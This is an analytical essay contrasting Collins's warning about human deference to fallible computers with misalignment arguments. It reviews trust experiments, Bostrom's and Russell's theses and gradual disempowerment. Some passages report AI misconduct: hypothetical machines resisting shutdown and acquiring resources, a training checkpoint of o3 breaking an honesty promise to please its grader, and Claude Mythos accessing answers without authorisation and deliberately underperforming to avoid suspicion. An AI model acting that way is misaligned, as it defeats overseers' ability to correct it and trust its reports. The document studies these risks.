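*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Collins's point about rare errors. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for an answer chosen in advance. In the first experiment, some students had an assistant that was right in the first four conversations, and they were told so each time. For 24 of these students, it then argued for a false answer in the fifth. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an average of about 46 points, almost exactly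 the same as the shift towards the assistant's answer in the whole group, which included students who heard a true answer. A good record had evidently made the assistant persuasive whether or not it was right. But the sample is tiny, and the fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about.

Jones and colleagues also found support for Collins's claim about fluency. Conversation with an LLM persuaded people much more than simply being told the answer it favoured. LLMs persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, although those advisers were other participants and not experts. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

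### What reduces deference

When Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without these measures, but still accepted more than half. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one. When reminded of this at each question, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while people without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41% of the time.

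Feedback seems to matter most. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. People without feedback could not tell the two apart. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38%, not a meaningful difference. People get no such feedback on much of what they ask chatbots about, such as a medical worry or a quarrel with a partner.

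Convenience plays a part too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. When the recommendation differed from their answer, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but no more willing to take correct advice.

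Experts doing their own work also seem fairly resistant. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. More of these switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one (38) than corrected a mistake (29). The harmful switches made up about 7% of all estimates. This figure is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, which covers only cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often harmful switches happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

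The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier research. Nine studies detected automation bias and four did not. In all four, experts worked on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were often in a hurry. Collins's theory of expertise would predict roughly this, because members of a specialist community have expertise they can use to correct the machine. Experiments on film trivia may therefore exaggerate how much professionals surrender at work.

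Part of the difference may be that the cadets and medical experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This cannot be the full explanation, because participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had also done so, and a conversation still changed many of their minds.

### Collins's remedies

Collins wants to prevent the surrender by making the limits of computers widely known. He thinks AI researchers should be the first to announce what their machines cannot do, as physicists are expected to. When a promising gravitational-wave signal appeared in September 2015, physicists spent five months looking for flaws in their own work before telling the public. High-energy physicists go further and set up opposing groups inside the same team. Baum calls gravitational-wave physics a bad model for AI because AI affects society far more and AI researchers already pay too little attention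 to ethics.

Since the companies have products to sell, Collins also wants outsiders to act as a "red team" that attacks the systems to expose their weaknesses. He thinks it is useful for critics to declare that AI will never manage some task without a particular advance. If they are wrong, everyone will learn something, provided the developers explain how they did it. Critics need access to the machines for this. Collins notes that the maker of GPT-3, an early LLM, refused access to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had to find an unofficial way to test it. The fringe-physics chatbots are an example of the public demonstrations he has in mind.

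He also wants AI to face his demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges would question the machine on many subjects over a long period. One of his examples is the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". To translate this into French, a machine must work out that "it" refers to the suitcase, because the French word for suitcase is feminine. By 2020, programs could handle about 90% of such puzzles, but Collins suspected that engineers had merely patched the problem.

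These remedies might lower people's general trust in AI, and Shaw and Nave found that those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But people who have seen a demonstration that chatbots can fail still do not know which of today's answers is wrong, whereas participants in the experiments learned this from feedback. Such a demonstration could also make people more likely to reject good advice, as the West Point cadets did. A hospital or an employer could apply the experimental results more directly by having staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and by telling them promptly, wherever possible, which was right.

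## How does Collins's warning differ from arguments about misaligned AI?

Collins argues that surrendering to computers is dangerous because they are worse than people take them to be. Many AI researchers worry more about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals other than those its developers or users intended. A misaligned system could be extremely good at what it does, which would make it more dangerous.

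### A capable machine with the wrong goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) builds the argument from two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could aim only to calculate the digits of pi. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some steps help with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals are likely to take them. The pi machine would calculate fewer digits if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both. It would also have reasons to become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

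A modest goal does not remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking as long as no other action serves its goal better. It might cooperate with people while that helped and turn against them when it no longer did.

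In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those variables. For example, a program that plans delivery routes only to save time and fuel will leave out the drivers' breaks. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

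Neither version requires the machine to understand people the way people understand each other. Bostrom's first thesis concerns what is possible, so the argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not how often training will produce bad ones. He adds that a machine facing equally powerful rivals may have less reason to expand.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide some evidence on this. They tested whether training teaches models to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, at the expense of what developers want. Pleasing the grader is hard to distinguish from doing what developers want, because the grader usually rewards both. The team therefore took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented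 documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The copies then took a coding test in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and finishing the task.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. This run included no safety training, so the results do not describe the models that OpenAI released, and breaking a promise in a coding test is far less serious than seizing resources. Still, the late version was much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded, although the training was meant to improve capabilities. In some of its written reasoning,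 the model also acknowledged the conflict before siding with the grader. It had registered its developers' wishes and still went against them, so a poor grasp of the social situation does not explain the failure.

### Where the two warnings meet and part

| | The surrender | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What must the machine be able to do? | Seem competent enough for people to defer to it | Plan well enough to reach its goal despite obstacles |
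| Where does the fault lie? | In people's mistaken trust | In the goal the machine has acquired |
| Do the victims notice? | Often not, because the machine seems helpful | Perhaps too late, if it cooperates until cooperation stops paying |
| What would help? | Publicity about the machine's limits, prompt feedback and staff who can overrule it | Better ways of setting and testing goals, and of stopping the machine |

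Collins does not seem to have answered Bostrom or Russell directly. His 2021 and 2024 papers do not cite Bostrom, and the only work by Russell they cite is a textbook, for the point that some people consider a thermostat intelligent. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the fringe-physics chatbots, mentions one study of misalignment in passing. According to a review in the Norwegian periodical Ny Tid, Collins's 2018 book discusses the ideas of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil about machines taking over.

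In 2021 Collins argued that a machine would need to be able to form its own culture before it could be inclined to overpower its makers. That would put it at level V of his six levels, and he thinks it is probably sensible not to build one. Bostrom's pi machine needs no culture and has no ill will; it takes resources because they are useful. Bostrom would probably say that Collins is expecting human motives in a machine. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as though aliens would be attracted to the same women as the artist.

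Bostrom also warns against the mistake that worries Collins. He notes that people credit very simple programs, such as the early chatbot ELIZA, with minds.

Collins could reply that a machine would need to understand social life to outwit a whole society. This is a reasonable objection to stories of a sudden takeover, but a machine may be able to manipulate people without belonging to their group. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, LLMs were already more persuasive than the human advisers.

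Collins thinks computers can be dangerous with hardly any intelligence. He writes that simple control systems, such as those that run missile launchers, could "destroy us by accident." He can therefore reject the singularity and still think computers might cause a catastrophe. If a simple controller could cause one, a machine that plans well but understands people badly surely could too.

The two warnings also call for different remedies. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a paper from the same sociological tradition, sorts LLM failures into 13 kinds and traces them to one main cause, the models' sources of information, which suggests better sources as a remedy. Better sources would not help with a misaligned machine, which would use what it learned to pursue the wrong goal more effectively. A machine with good goals can still get its facts wrong, and people can still surrender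 to it.

### Retrospective socialisation

Collins has his own explanation of why LLMs lack reliable values. In the 2024 paper, he argues that children gain a sense of truth when their parents name things consistently, and that this sense is the first part of a moral compass. Relatives and neighbours reinforce it by describing the world in the same way. Some families teach unusual values, but they generally remain isolated. On the internet, however, people with outlying views can attract followers and grow rich.

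An LLM misses the early upbringing a child gets and starts at roughly the point where a schoolchild can already read. Collins writes that if ChatGPT were human, people might call it a psychopath because it makes things up without being troubled by it. He considers its condition worse, because it does not know what truth is.

Developers then try to supply what is missing, a process Collins calls retrospective socialisation. People rank the LLM's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the LLM further to give answers that the second model scores highly. Collins describes the programmers as surrogate parents. In one of his examples, an early version of GPT-4 began to answer a question about making a bomb, and a later version refused. He also mentions workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Their judgements were usable, and he takes this as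 a sign that some basic moral categories are common to many societies. OpenAI admitted that even after this training, GPT-4 could still produce hate speech and advice on planning attacks.

Collins likens this to older AI, in which programmers wrote rules by hand. The comparison is only partly right, because the second model learns from examples of human judgement. But he has a point that values added late may not go very deep. Højmark and colleagues are similarly concerned that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. Their o3 experiment did not test this, because the versions of o3 it used had received no safety training.

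Collins's alternative is to bring a machine up in a family. This would prevent misalignment only if the machine came to share human values as well as understand them, and Collins has given a reason to doubt that it would. In 2021 he counted HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a level III machine because it speaks fluently and grasps social context, but he remarked that it happens to be a psychopath. That comes close to accepting Bostrom's first thesis. In 2024 Collins argued that human intelligence depends on moral integrity, because people cannot work together productively without it. That may be true of a society, but one member can understand other people's trust and exploit it.

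### Who chooses the values?

Even if retrospective socialisation worked, somebody would have to decide which values to instil. OpenAI said that it wanted GPT-4 to reflect the values of a wide range of users and that it would consult the public. Collins asks who decides which people count as the public. In 2024 the answer seemed to be the wealthy founders of AI companies. He gives the example of Musk, who bought Twitter and reopened Donald Trump's account. Somebody else might buy OpenAI or Google in the same way. Collins argues that it is irresponsible to leave such matters to rich individuals and the market, whether or not one approves of Musk's decision.

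Collins and colleagues add that whoever can remove harmful material from a model can also insert it, which makes malignment possible. A model that promoted its owner's propaganda would be doing what the owner wanted, so it would not be misaligned in Bostrom's sense, but it would still endanger the public.

Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports Russell's reply to a related complaint, that alignment means imposing one morality on everybody. Russell says that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single universal set of values to put into machines, and he considers it dangerous folly to try to give machines values at all. His reply answers the complaint about uniformity but does not settle whose wishes a machine should follow when people disagree.

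### Machines that change people

Collins sees two problems. The first is aligning machines with people, and if nobody solves it, the second is that machines will end up "aligning us with them". If machines join the conversations of the groups that bring people up and nobody can tell, those groups may lose what makes them distinct, and newcomers will have nothing distinct to learn. People would then absorb the machines' values, which Collins believes are either nonexistent or those of hidden controllers. He fears a population that can no longer tell truth from falsehood, which the philosopher Hannah Arendt considered ideal for totalitarian rule.

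He finds this prospect more terrifying than a singularity because the people he describes, unlike slaves, would have lost the standards that could let them notice something was wrong. But his evidence is thin, and is mainly that social media has already changed how groups form.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss of control, also without a sudden takeover, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, for instance, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, wages shrink and people lose influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence politics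 and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture comes closest to Collins's. A destructive ideology used to need human followers, so it tended to die out when it ruined the communities that held it. AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. But Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will be more competitive than people at almost everything. They use Collins's favourite example, the calculator, to make the opposite point. They write that a calculator still needed a person to understand when and how to apply the arithmetic, whereas AI can increasingly do that too. If machines made few mistakes, Collins's remedy of exposing those mistakes would do little.

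*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The surrender does not require this, since Collins thought existing computers were good enough to cause it. The two processes could also overlap. A firm may replace its staff with a machine that understands customers badly, just because it is cheap, leaving customers with nobody to correct its mistakes.

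### Handing decisions to better machines

People may also cede decisions to AI because they expect it to decide better than they would, and they may be right. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Joshua Achiam on this prospect. In his view, Anthropic stands for a machine god that watches over humanity, and OpenAI for people who keep the tools of their own progress. Achiam has worked at OpenAI, so this is a rival's description of Anthropic.

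The worry comes from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its model should behave. Achiam agreed with many of its provisions but thought they might give Claude "a huge amount of authority" to make complex ethical decisions.

Ceding decisions to AI because it decides better differs from the surrender Collins describes, which rests on a mistake about the computer's competence. Exposing that mistake removes the reason to defer. But the case for handing decisions to a better decision-maker grows stronger the more competent the AI proves to be. Opponents then need other arguments, such as that the AI may have the wrong goals, or that people are entitled to govern themselves even if they do it less well.

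Collins would probably first challenge the claim that the machines are competent. Excelling where the rules are fixed does not show that a machine can govern, because people disagree about what counts as governing well. If machines did prove good at governing, his warning about stupid computers would no longer apply to them, but the other two arguments still would.

### Does Collins neglect ethics?

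Baum complained in 2020 that Collins treats AI too much as a science and too little as a field with serious ethical and social consequences. The 2024 paper partly answers this by making morality part of intelligence and discussing badly paid workers, the power of company owners and the threat of fascism.

Baum also wanted to know which capabilities researchers should pursue. Collins says little about this beyond advising against level V and remarking that the still more alien machines of level VI could also be hazardous. Baum's other question was how society could steer the field. Collins objects to letting the rich choose the values but does not propose an institution to choose them instead. He still calls the reproduction of human intelligence "the scientific problem" and wants sociologists to help solve it. If Bostrom is right, solving it could make machines more dangerous, because a machine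 brought up among people would know them better without necessarily caring about them.

### Could the two dangers make each other worse?

People who defer to a system oversee it poorly, and developers rely partly on human judgements to train their models. If the people who rank answers prefer fluent ones that they cannot check, training will favour answers that look right. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which aims to please a flawed grader will put looking correct ahead of being correct. People will catch fewer errors as its answers become more convincing.

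They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer who asked only whether the result looked plausible would have missed this.

The evidence that the dangers compound is still indirect. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they were solving puzzles, and the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* deferred to the AI much less often. Neither experiment had people supervise a model that was trying to evade their oversight.

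Collins's message could backfire, because someone who has learned to think of computers as stupid may not watch for one that plans well. The public would need to understand that a machine can be ignorant of social life and still be very good at reaching a goal. Outside testers, and staff with the time and authority to overrule a machine, would offer some protection against both dangers. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that give it up.
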